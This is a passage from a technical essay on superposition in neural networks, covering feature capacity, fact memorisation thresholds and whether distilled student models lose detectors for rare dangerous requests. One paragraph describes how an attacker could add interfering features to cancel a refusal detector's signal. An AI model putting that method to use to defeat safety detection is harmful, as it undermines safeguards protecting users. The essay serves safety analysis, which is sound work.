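with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 cut to 1. The multiplier λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D.

Suppose there are 3 dimensions, a kurtosis of 11, and six features with importances of 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula becomes C_i = 1.25 v_i/λ − 0.25. The first two features get a dimension each, leaving one for the other four. If the next three features share it, their capacities sum to 1, so 1.25 × 2.5/λ − 0.75 = 1 and λ is about 1.79.

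| Importance | Capacity | Share of the feature's effect that the model reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The marginal value of capacity at the cutoff is 2λ², or about 6.4. For the last feature, the marginal value of the first sliver of capacity is only 0.5, so it gets none. It would get some if its importance rose above 2λ/(k − 1), which is about 0.36, or if all six features became much sparser. At a kurtosis of 101, where each feature is present less than 2 per cent of the time, it gets 0.025 of a dimension with its importance unchanged. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, features no longer share dimensions, and only the three most important get capacity (with a tie for third place).

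All six features in this example are equally frequent, since they have the same variance and kurtosis. Their importances are therefore not frequencies, and the example doesn't show that the rarest feature is dropped first. If a feature became ten times rarer but took the same values when present, it would have a tenth of the variance and ten times the kurtosis.

The derivation extends to this case if each feature keeps its own kurtosis. Ignoring the feature with importance 0.5 adds (k − 1)v² = 2.5 to the loss. If that feature becomes ten times rarer, its kurtosis rises to 110. Its importance falls to 0.05 after the feature is rescaled to a variance of 1, so ignoring it adds only about 0.27. The model still keeps it, giving it 0.012 of a dimension and reproducing 39 per cent of its effect, slightly more than before. If instead its frequency stays the same and its importance falls from 0.5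 to 0.16, ignoring it adds about as much to the loss, 0.26, but the model drops it because its importance would have to exceed 0.33 for the model to keep it.

Two features can be worth the same to the average loss, yet the model may keep the rare one and drop the unimportant one. In knapsack terms, the rare feature's value fell by a factor of about nine, but so did the capacity it needed.

### The two effects of frequency

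The loss in Elhage and colleagues' toy model shows the same thing more directly. When features are sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain a single feature. For simplicity, let that feature have the value 1. If feature i has frequency p_i, these inputs contribute approximately

Σ_i p_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} p_i I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)².

The first sum is the error from outputting a feature too weakly, or not at all, when it is present. The second is the error from false alarms, where feature i is present and the model also outputs feature j, which is absent. Elhage and colleagues wrote this loss for features of equal frequency. When frequencies differ, each term is multiplied by the frequency of the feature that is present.

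The frequency of a rare feature r therefore multiplies both the benefit of representing r and the false alarms that r sets off in other features, making both small. The false alarms that other features set off in r depend on how common those features are and on the importance of r, but not on r's frequency.

For example, suppose that r occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a common feature c occurs once in 100, and both have importance 1. Suppose also that their directions overlap by 0.3, so each false alarm has a squared error of 0.09. Representing r prevents an average error of 0.0001 per input. But the false alarms that r causes in c add 0.000009, and those that c causes in r add 0.0009. So r isn't worth representing, because doing so adds about nine times as much error as it prevents.

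Raising the importance of r to 10 doesn't help. The benefit rises to 0.001, but false alarms in r now add 0.009 to the loss, still nine times the benefit. This is because importance applies to every error in reading r, including errors on inputs where r is absent. Representing r becomes worthwhile only if the model reduces its overlap with other features. The more important r is, the more the model can lower its loss by moving other features out of the way, until r has a dimension to itself. That is why the second feature in the two-feature model took over the whole dimension once its importance was high enough.

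If r instead becomes ten times more frequent, the benefit again rises to 0.001. The loss from false alarms that r causes in c rises to 0.00009, but the loss from false alarms in r stays at 0.0009. The total loss from false alarms is 0.00099, just below the benefit, so r becomes barely worth representing. A loss weight of 10 on the inputs that contain r would have the same effect, because it multiplies the same terms. The weight above 25 in the knapsack example was this kind of weight. A weight on the refusal itself, applied to all inputs, would be more like importance, because it would penalise refusing harmless requests as well as answering dangerous ones.

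The model can also keep r by giving it a bias of −0.3. The false alarms from c then disappear, and r reads as 0.7 instead of 1 when it is present. This preserves 91 per cent of the benefit, and all the remaining loss is proportional to the frequency of r. A high threshold like this suits a rare feature well, but it makes the model miss weak instances. For example, if a dangerous request showed the feature at a strength of 0.2, the feature would read as zero.

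In these models, each feature has the same importance on every input, but a high-stakes feature might matter enormously in one context and hardly at all in others. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests context-dependent importance with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Half of the features counted towards the loss on "comedy" inputs and the other half on "tragedy" inputs, but nothing in the input indicated which kind it was. The trained models represented about 16 to 18 features, much like models with fixed feature importance. Only average importance mattered, so being vital in an unusual context gave a feature no advantage.

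When the features themselves differed by context, with comedy features zero in tragedies and tragedy features zero in comedies, the model instead represented all 20. A model that can recognise a dangerous context might similarly have a separate feature for something like "asks for quantities, in a request about toxins". Such a feature would rarely be present, so it would cause little interference, but the model would first need to compute it.

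### When common features are dropped

*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) appears to contradict all this. Jain gave the features in Elhage and colleagues' model different frequencies. When all features were equally important, the model failed to represent the few most common ones and kept rarer ones instead. Jain had not expected this and had no explanation for it. In the comments, one reader suggested that the common features were the hardest to represent, and another suggested that the bias term accounted for them.

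Both suggestions are probably right. By Guo and colleagues' formula, ignoring a feature with values between 0 and 1 adds a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the expression used earlier. This loss rises with the feature's frequency p up to p = 2/3, then falls. Ignoring a feature that is always present adds no more loss than ignoring one that is present a third of the time, because the model can output a constant 0.5 for it and never be off by more than 0.5. Dense features also interfere with almost every other feature, so they are poorly suited to superposition.

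Suppose a model has one dimension for three equally important features. One is present in 90 per cent of inputs, and the other two in 25 per cent each. Representing the most common feature alone lowers the loss by 0.098. Pairing it with one of the rarer features lowers the loss by only 0.090, because the two interfere when both are present, which happens often. Pairing the two rarer features with each other lowers it by 0.115, so the best choice is to drop the most common feature.

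This explains Jain's result if the most common features were present in most inputs. In the pentagon experiment, all the features were sparse. At frequencies of 5 per cent and below, the p²/4 term is negligible and a feature's value is almost proportional to its frequency, so the model drops the rarest feature first. The two experiments fall on opposite sides of the peak. A behaviour needed once in a million inputs is far to the sparse side, so Jain's result gives no reason to expect a model to favour it.

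Jain also found that models represented fewer features when frequencies were unequal. None of the models with five features and two dimensions represented all five. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that unequal frequencies raise the width needed to represent every feature.

### What the toy models leave out

The most serious omission in the toy models is depth. They receive their features as inputs and have one layer in which to store or combine them. A language model has to work out over many layers that a request is dangerous, and a shortage of capacity in any of them could make it fail to do so. The toy models do include some computation. Scherlis and colleagues' model adds up squares, and Elhage and colleagues trained another to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which it did in superposition when the features were sparse enough. But these tasks treat each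 feature separately, whereas a refusal may depend on a combination of features that are each harmless alone.

The formulas also assume that features occur independently, but real features often occur together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, when two features always appeared together and the model had room for only one, it stored roughly their sum and lost the difference between them. This loss may matter more for dangerous requests than their rarity does. A small model might accurately represent what a question about growing a dangerous pathogen shares with ordinary microbiology questions but lose what distinguishes it, leaving the model unable to identify which questions to refuse.

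The theory describes the arrangement of features with the lowest loss, but gradient descent, the usual training method, often fails to find it. In the five-feature experiment, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the best result, because training got stuck in other arrangements. A company that trains only one large student can't choose the best of several. That student could therefore lack a feature it had room for because training got stuck in a worse arrangement.

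Small superposition models train on artificial data with squared error, whereas language models train on text with cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other losses and architectures. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors. These people's names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text, which is an informal sign that rarity alone doesn't exclude a feature from a large model.

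## Whether language models drop rare features or blur them

A model with limited space can drop a rare feature or blur it, meaning that it keeps the feature but with more interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that language models mostly blur rare features. If a language model has dropped the feature that marks a dangerous request, nothing in its activations separates that request from a harmless one, whereas blurring leaves a noisy signal that further training could use.

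### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues used Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with features that were equally important but differed in frequency. Under weak superposition, the model represents the most frequent features almost perfectly and ignores the rest. Nearly all of its loss comes from the missing features, so

L ≈ (4/3) Σ p_i,

where the sum runs over the missing features and p_i is the frequency of feature i. The factor 4/3 is the average square of a feature's value when it is present, since the values range from 0 to 2. As in the knapsack calculation, the model does best to leave out the rarest features.

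Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, but their directions overlap and the loss comes from interference. Frequent features get vectors slightly longer than 1 and nearly at right angles to each other, while rarer features get shorter vectors that overlap more. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rare features crowd into a small part of the space, where they stay fairly distinct from the frequent ones but can overlap heavily with each other. In some of their trained models, the rare features pointed in almost the same direction, with an average squared overlap close to 1, and this overlap hardly fell as the models became wider.

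A model in this state could represent that a request is unusual without representing what makes it unusual. That might be enough if all the features sharing a direction were dangers, since the model could refuse every such request, but not if the direction also represented harmless topics such as beekeeping.

Liu and colleagues kept the data the same and switched between the two regimes by changing the weight decay, an optimizer setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. With a weight decay of 0.1, the vectors of rare features shrank to almost nothing, which gave weak superposition. With a value of −1, the optimizer pulled every vector towards a length of 1, which gave strong superposition.

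In models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the loss under strong superposition was roughly inversely proportional to the width for all three feature-frequency distributions tested. Under weak superposition, how fast the loss fell with width depended on how quickly the feature frequencies fell off. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width should lower the loss by only about 13 per cent under weak superposition, compared with about half under strong superposition.

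As the previous section described, Guo and colleagues, from the same research group, reached both regimes by changing the width, which counts against the objection that a negative weight decay forces the model to keep every feature. When frequencies were moderately unequal, the frequent features in their models had slightly shorter vectors than the rare ones, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result, even though the frequent features had less interference. So a short vector isn't a reliable sign that a model has blurred a feature, and greater interference is a better one.

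### Evidence from four model families

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output layer, which has one vector per token. A model scores a possible next token by measuring how far its final activations extend along that token's vector.

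Every token had a vector of substantial length, although the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and the models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as one over the width, but the measurements were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a curve to them. They did fit one to the models' losses on four collections of text:

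L = C/m^a + L₀.

Here m is the width and L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, which was estimated separately for each family and collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts. Token frequency in these texts is roughly proportional to one over rank. With such frequencies, the loss under weak superposition would fall much more slowly as width grows, so the result is evidence that the models don't simply drop rare tokens.

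The exponent is weaker evidence for blurring in particular, because other mechanisms could produce a similar one. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which many units perform the same task with independent errors. This also makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to width, though they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. *Predictable Confabulations* connects strong superposition with factual recall, which improves with model size and how often a topic comes up.

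### The same features at two widths

When a model of width m represents many more directions than it has dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. About m²/2 directions can fit with overlaps that small. For a teacher of width 4,096, the typical overlap is about 1/64, and for a student of width 1,024, it is about 1/32.

| | Width 4,096 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap | 1/64 | 1/32 |
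| Squared overlap | 1/4,096 | 1/1,024 |
| Directions that fit nearly at right angles | about 8.4 million | about 524,000 |

The student is a quarter as wide as the teacher, so its squared interference is four times as large, and it has room for only a sixteenth as many nearly perpendicular directions. If the teacher represents two million features, they can all be nearly perpendicular. In the student, about three quarters of those features can't be, and under strong superposition these will mostly be the rarest.

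*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the interference at a single readout as roughly √(k/m) when k features are present at once. With 50 features present, that is 0.11 in the teacher and 0.22 in the student.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose both models contain a detector for a rare danger. Its reading averages 1 when the danger is present and 0 when it is absent, and interference adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in one model and 0.22 in the other. Each model refuses whenever the reading is above a threshold.

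| Width | Threshold | Dangerous requests missed | False alarms per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.03% | 129,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 50% | 3 |

The teacher's detector is nearly perfect. The student can catch almost every dangerous request if it also refuses about one harmless request in eight. If it instead matches the teacher's three false alarms per million, it misses half of the dangerous requests. Without any detector, it would refuse dangerous and harmless requests at the same rate.

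Training on the average loss would favour a high threshold. If one request in a million is dangerous, and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the student's average loss is lowest at a threshold of about 1.17. At that threshold, the student misses 79 per cent of dangerous requests. The teacher's best threshold is about 0.67, where it misses only 0.14 per cent. The student could therefore look to a user as if it had dropped the feature completely.

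However, the developer could recover much of the student's ability to detect dangerous requests by lowering the threshold, without widening the model. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the student would fall to about 0.84. The student would then miss 23 per cent of dangerous requests and raise about 76 false alarms per million harmless ones. If the student had dropped the feature, it would first have to relearn it, which would take capacity from something else.

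A real network might also do better than a single threshold. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that when features overlap, one weighted sum of the activations generally can't give the exact probability that a feature is present, because what the activations indicate about one feature depends on which others are present. They compare this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. A language model could make such corrections over several layers, but they would also take up capacity.

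However, the table assumes that interference from different features partly cancels out, as it does on typical inputs. An attacker could add features that all interfere in the same direction. In the teacher, 64 features that each overlap with the danger by −1/64 would cancel its signal completely, and in the student 32 would be enough. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a general gap of this kind between typical and worst-case inputs. With well-spread directions, a simple threshold can correctly identify most combinations of up to roughly m/log n features out of n, but all combinations only up to roughly √m features.

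Evidence suggests that models represent harmful intent in general quite clearly. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a linear direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each kind are enough to find it. It also cautions that the usual summary score for detectors, which averages over all false-alarm rates, can hide poor results when false alarms must be rare. If a danger occurs once in a million requests, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

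### Beyond the output layer

A token is a much simpler feature than "answering this request would do irreversible harm". In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that Liu and colleagues' measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what makes the loss fall with width in the rest of the network.

The output layer may also be less crowded than the inner layers. By the m²/2 rule, 50,000 tokens can all have nearly perpendicular vectors once the width is above about 320, whereas an inner layer may have to represent millions of features. Another reason to expect the output layer to keep a vector for every token is that a model has to give a rare token a low probability almost everywhere, which it can do by pointing the token's vector away from the model's usual activations. Liu and colleagues suggest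 this as one reason that language models reach strong superposition without negative weight decay. A model could therefore have a long vector for a rare word and still not detect when the word is needed.

Whether a network drops or blurs features can also depend on its loss function. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. The network handled half the features and dropped the rest when it was trained on squared error. When it was trained on higher powers of the error, which penalise large errors more heavily, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100. The toy models blur features under squared error, but they only have to store features, not compute anything new from them.

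Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, assume that a distilled student keeps as many of its teacher's most important features as its width allows and drops the rest. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. They estimated that one of its layers had about 28,700 features and that a student with a width of 128 would drop about 25,200 of them.

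The narrower students had higher losses, which closely matched the prediction after Sarkar and Deka fitted a scale factor and added a constant. However, even a student as wide as the teacher had a loss of 0.586 nats per token, 44 per cent of the narrowest student's 1.320, which suggests that much of the narrowest student's loss was not due to width. Simple probes detected French, legal and medical text about as accurately from the narrowest student's activations as from the teacher's.

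Blurring would also explain these results, because it would raise the loss in narrower students and leave broad properties readable. Finding out whether the missing features are gone would require probing the students for individual rare features, which Sarkar and Deka leave for future work.

### Rare concepts in learned dictionaries

An earlier finding from Anthropic looks like direct evidence that language models drop rare features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each learned a dictionary of directions and used a few of them at a time to reconstruct the activations. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries.

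The dictionaries contained common concepts and missed rare ones, though larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. For example, chemical elements often mentioned in text nearly always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million entries in use, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens for an even chance. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion entries.

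But a language model can represent a concept that has no entry in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The dictionary is a separate, smaller model with its own limited capacity and loss, so it can miss some of the concepts the language model represents. It can also represent a concept by combining more general entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

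*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that, in the simplest case, a dictionary with N entries learns the N most frequent features. This is the knapsack rule when every feature takes up the same amount of capacity. The paper also shows that a dictionary could learn far fewer features when some of them vary along a curve or surface, because it can keep lowering its loss by covering one common feature of this kind with more and more entries. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether this happens with real language models.

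Rare concepts may also be missing because the dictionary learns them slowly. In Vafaii and colleagues' analysis, ordinary gradient descent corrects a feature's direction more slowly in proportion to its rarity. They tested several methods on artificial data with 16,384 features. Their own method, which compensates for rarity, detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the standard methods did. Every dictionary had exactly one entry per feature, so a shortage of entries can't explain the difference.

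To check whether a student still represents a rare danger, a developer would do better to train a probe directly on the student's activations, using labelled examples of that danger, than to train one on the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, and those that used dictionary entries did worse on average.

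## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it

If training allocates capacity by loss, a model should store a fact only once it appears often enough. Gu and colleagues tested this with invented biographies, which a model can't infer from anything else it has read. Their models stored almost none of the biographies below a certain frequency, even after thousands of exposures to each one, but stored most of them somewhat above that frequency.

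### Biographies mixed into web text

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO." The researchers drew every value at random and varied the wording and order of the sentences. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence and counted only exact answers as correct. Random guessing scores 0.44 per cent.

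With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters had an accuracy of 0.8 per cent or less when biographies made up at most 25 per cent of the training text. Accuracy was 7 per cent at a share of 30 per cent, 40 per cent at a share of 40 per cent, and 58 per cent at a share of 45 per cent. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to a share of 30 per cent, then reached about 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. Accuracy also jumped as model size increased at a fixed share, and the jump occurred at a smaller size when the share was larger.

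These shares are large, but each biography is a tiny part of the text. When 320,000 biographies make up 30 per cent of the text, each one is about a millionth of it.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the low scores were due to too few exposures to each biography. They trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a share of 20 per cent, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and it still scored near zero. In another comparison, they varied the share but kept exposures at roughly 400 per biography. The model scored 0.5 per cent at a share of 20 per cent, 40 per cent at a share of 40 per cent, and 87 per cent at a share of 80 per cent.

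The last figure shows that this model had room for most of the biographies. Too few exposures can't explain the failure at 20 per cent either, since all three runs had the same number. The runs differed in how much web text they mixed with the biographies. More web text lowers the biographies' weight in the average loss, which makes other uses of the capacity more valuable. It also puts more training between exposures, which gives the model more opportunity to forget.

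### The best use of limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by working out what an ideal learner would do. They measure a model's capacity as the number of bits someone could learn about the facts of the world by inspecting the trained model. In earlier experiments, this was about two bits per parameter. The ideal learner, called an optimal bounded-capacity learner, reaches the lowest expected loss of any training procedure whose models hold at most M bits.

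Suppose first that the data contain only random facts, all with the same frequency p. If H is the total uncertainty about them in bits, the lowest possible loss is

F(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that remains when the model knows every fact. As in the knapsack analysis, each stored bit lowers the average loss by p. For example, take 1,000 facts of ten bits each, where each fact comes up once in 1,000 inputs. A model with a capacity of 4,000 bits has a loss 6 bits above the minimum, and one with 5,000 bits has a loss 5 bits above it. The number of stored facts rises in a straight line with capacity, without a jump.

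Suppose the facts make up a share r of the training data and web text makes up the rest. Using one more bit of capacity for facts lowers the average loss by r × p. Using it for web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r) times the marginal value of capacity for web text alone. This marginal value falls as the model grows, because the ideal learner learns the most useful patterns in web text first. The ideal learner therefore uses all its capacity for web text until the marginal value falls to rp/(1 − r). If this happens at a capacity of M₀, then by the theorem a model with at most M₀ bits learns nothing about the facts, and one with at least M₀ + H bits learns all of them.

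A model therefore needs only H bits of extra capacity to go from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them. The five attributes of one biography contain about 46 bits, so H is about 15 million bits for 320,000 biographies. At two bits per parameter, that takes about 7 million parameters, a small increase when the models range from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

### The threshold frequency

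The same reasoning gives a threshold frequency for a single fact, below which a model of a given size doesn't store it. Language models' loss on web text usually follows a power law,

F_web(M) = C + A × M^(−α),

where A and α are constants. The marginal value of capacity is the slope of this curve, Aα × M^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact with frequency f in the whole mixture is worth f. If the facts make up only a small share of the data, the model should store the fact when f is larger than the slope, so

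f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

The exponent is larger than 1, so the threshold falls faster than the model grows. To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with steeply falling frequencies and mixed them into web text at a share of 1 per cent. For each model size, they set the threshold at the frequency of the first group on which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152.

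For a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters, a fact must appear about 14 times as often (10^1.152) under the measured exponent, or about 19 times as often under the predicted one. If the teacher can barely store a fact that appears once in 10 million inputs, it must appear about once in 520,000 to 700,000 for the student to store it. The student would lose facts with frequencies between the teacher's threshold and its own, even if its training data included all of them.

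The earlier jumps fit this formula less well. The threshold share per biography was only three or four times lower in the 410-million-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one, whereas the formula predicts it would be eight to ten times lower. Those runs weren't designed to locate thresholds precisely, and the larger model saw each biography fewer times. Gu and colleagues also didn't repeat most runs because training was expensive, and they trained their two largest models on only 1 to 2 billion tokens. The factor of 14 to 19 is therefore a rough guide for a student with tens of billions of parameters.

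### Storing more by stating less

If each fact must reach a threshold frequency, a model may learn more facts from a dataset that contains fewer of them. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model. They discarded some biographies at random and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies still made up 20 per cent of the training text.

| Biographies kept | Share of training text per biography | Accuracy |
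|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 1 in 6.4 million | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1 in 4.0 million | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 23.5% |

Discarding 80,000 of the 800,000 biographies raised accuracy from 1.2 to 39.8 per cent. Accuracy seems to be measured over all 1.28 million biographies, since the model trained on a quarter of them scored just under 25 per cent on every attribute. If so, that model had learned nearly everything it was trained on. The threshold frequency here lies between one in 4.0 million and one in 3.6 million, which agrees with the same model's jump in accuracy between shares of 30 and 40 per cent.

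Discarding biographies also reduced general performance less than adding more biography text did. With discarding, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was about one percentage point lower than for a model trained on web text alone. Raising biographies' share of the training text to 30 per cent without discarding any lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and the model still learned almost none of them.

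The second remedy is to state facts compactly, so that each one takes fewer tokens and can appear more often. The researchers continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people, and added short strings containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these strings amounted to 10 per cent of the biography text, each fact became about twice as frequent and the model learned about four times as many facts as without the strings. At 30 per cent, each fact was about three times as frequent and the model learned about 20 times as many. Discarding half of the biographies, by comparison, led to about four times as many.

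A developer could try either remedy on dangerous requests, but the first would mean choosing which dangers the student may forget.

### Recall in released models

Researchers seldom know how often a fact appeared in a released model's training data, so they use substitutes. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and estimated how common each fact is from Wikipedia page views. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as a power of model size within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, although the slopes differed between families.

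The pattern also held across 30 models from several families, but only loosely. The researchers used it to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied recall of scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed, whether the details were right, and whether they were relevant. For 16 models from four families, the following formula explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality, scored from 0 to 1:

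quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. On a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.11 for one with 7 billion.

The smaller model would need a topic with about 1,600 times as many works to match the larger one, since 10^(1.48/0.46) ≈ 1,600. The factor in the biography experiments was only 14 to 19, but it measured how often each fact appeared, not the number of works on a topic. A new work mostly adds new facts and only occasionally repeats old ones, so the frequency of each fact rises much more slowly than the number of works. The two results would agree if a fact's frequency rose roughly as the number of works to the power 0.36 to 0.40. Smith and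 colleagues couldn't confirm this from their data, because they had no access to the models' training text and couldn't vary frequency and size separately.

Smith and colleagues explain their formula in terms of signal and noise. A fact's signal grows with its frequency in training, and the noise is interference, which falls as the model gets more dimensions. The model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the noise. In this account, the model stores a rare fact too weakly to recall it, whereas the ideal learner doesn't store it at all.

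Some of the errors look like blurring, because models often named a real paper but gave the wrong year or journal. A model that stored some facts about a paper and dropped others would make the same errors, since the title, year and journal are separate facts. Llama with 405 billion parameters got 72 per cent of its references fully right, while 13 per cent matched no work that the checker could find and 15 per cent fell in between. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 30, 42 and 28 per cent.

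The gradual decline is also compatible with a sharp threshold for each fact. The invented biographies all had the same frequency, so they crossed the threshold together. Papers on a topic range from famous to obscure and would cross it one by one as a model grows. The references that models recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one, which fits this pattern. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy rose with citations between 90 and 1,248, though it varied widely from paper to paper. Above 1,248, the model reproduced the details of papers almost word for word.

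Even large models recall many rare facts badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. Smith and colleagues extrapolate their formula to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic.

### How many facts fit in a matrix

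A simple model called a linear associative memory shows where such limits come from. It stores pairs, such as a city and its country, in a single matrix W with d rows and d columns. Each input x has a vector e_x, each output y has a vector u_y, and the simplest way to store the pairs is to add them up:

W = Σ u_y e_xᵀ.

The memory recalls the output for x by multiplying W by e_x and picking the output whose vector overlaps most with the result. The pairs interfere with each other because they all share one matrix.

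Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that an associative memory with d² parameters can store roughly in proportion to d² pairs if every input has a different output. They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the exact limit for very large d. A memory of width d can store p pairs if p ln p is below d²/2, and must get some wrong if it is above. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves this limit. The formula gives about 49,000 pairs for a width of 1,024 and about 630,000 for a width of 4,096. The best matrix raises each correct output's score just above the scores of competing outputs, so a full memory has little margin for error on any pair.

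These limits treat all pairs as equally important. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) compares three ways of adding together pairs whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank. Storing every pair with equal strength fails once there are too many. Storing each pair with a strength proportional to its frequency does better, because common pairs stand out from the noise. The best method stores roughly the d most frequent pairs with equal strength and omits the rest. When frequency falls as the square of rank, making the memory 16 times as wide divides the error rate by about 16 with this method, but by only about 2 with strengths proportional to frequency.

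In this simple memory, dropping rare facts completely gives a lower average error than storing them weakly. Real networks have many layers and may behave differently.

More data doesn't remove such a limit. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a model that predicts each word from the previous one through a bottleneck of limited width. They separated the excess loss into a part due to the limited width and a part due to too few examples. More data shrinks the second part, but the first can remain however much text the model sees. This is consistent with the 70-million-parameter model's failure after 3,000 exposures.

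However, a measured size limit also depends on how well the researchers tune the training settings. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measured the smallest width at which a transformer could memorise a whole set of facts. That width was much larger when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size than when they tuned more settings.

### From facts to refusals

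A birth date is arbitrary. It can't be derived from other facts, so a model must store it separately. If dangerous requests were an equally arbitrary list, a small student model would have to store each one separately too, and would fail to store many of them.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the errors a model makes when it has to tell a few arbitrary true claims from a great many false ones. If the model can store R nats per true claim and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones. The same limit applies, whatever the refusal threshold, to a student model that has to tell a few arbitrary dangerous requests from a great many harmless ones. With 5 nats per dangerous request, a student that refused every dangerous request would also refuse at least 0.7 per cent of harmless ones. If it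 refused only half of the dangerous requests, the limit would fall to about 0.001 per cent.

An arbitrary list is even harder to store in a linear associative memory when many inputs have the same output, as they would if the output were always a refusal. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can then fall from about d² pairs to as few as d.

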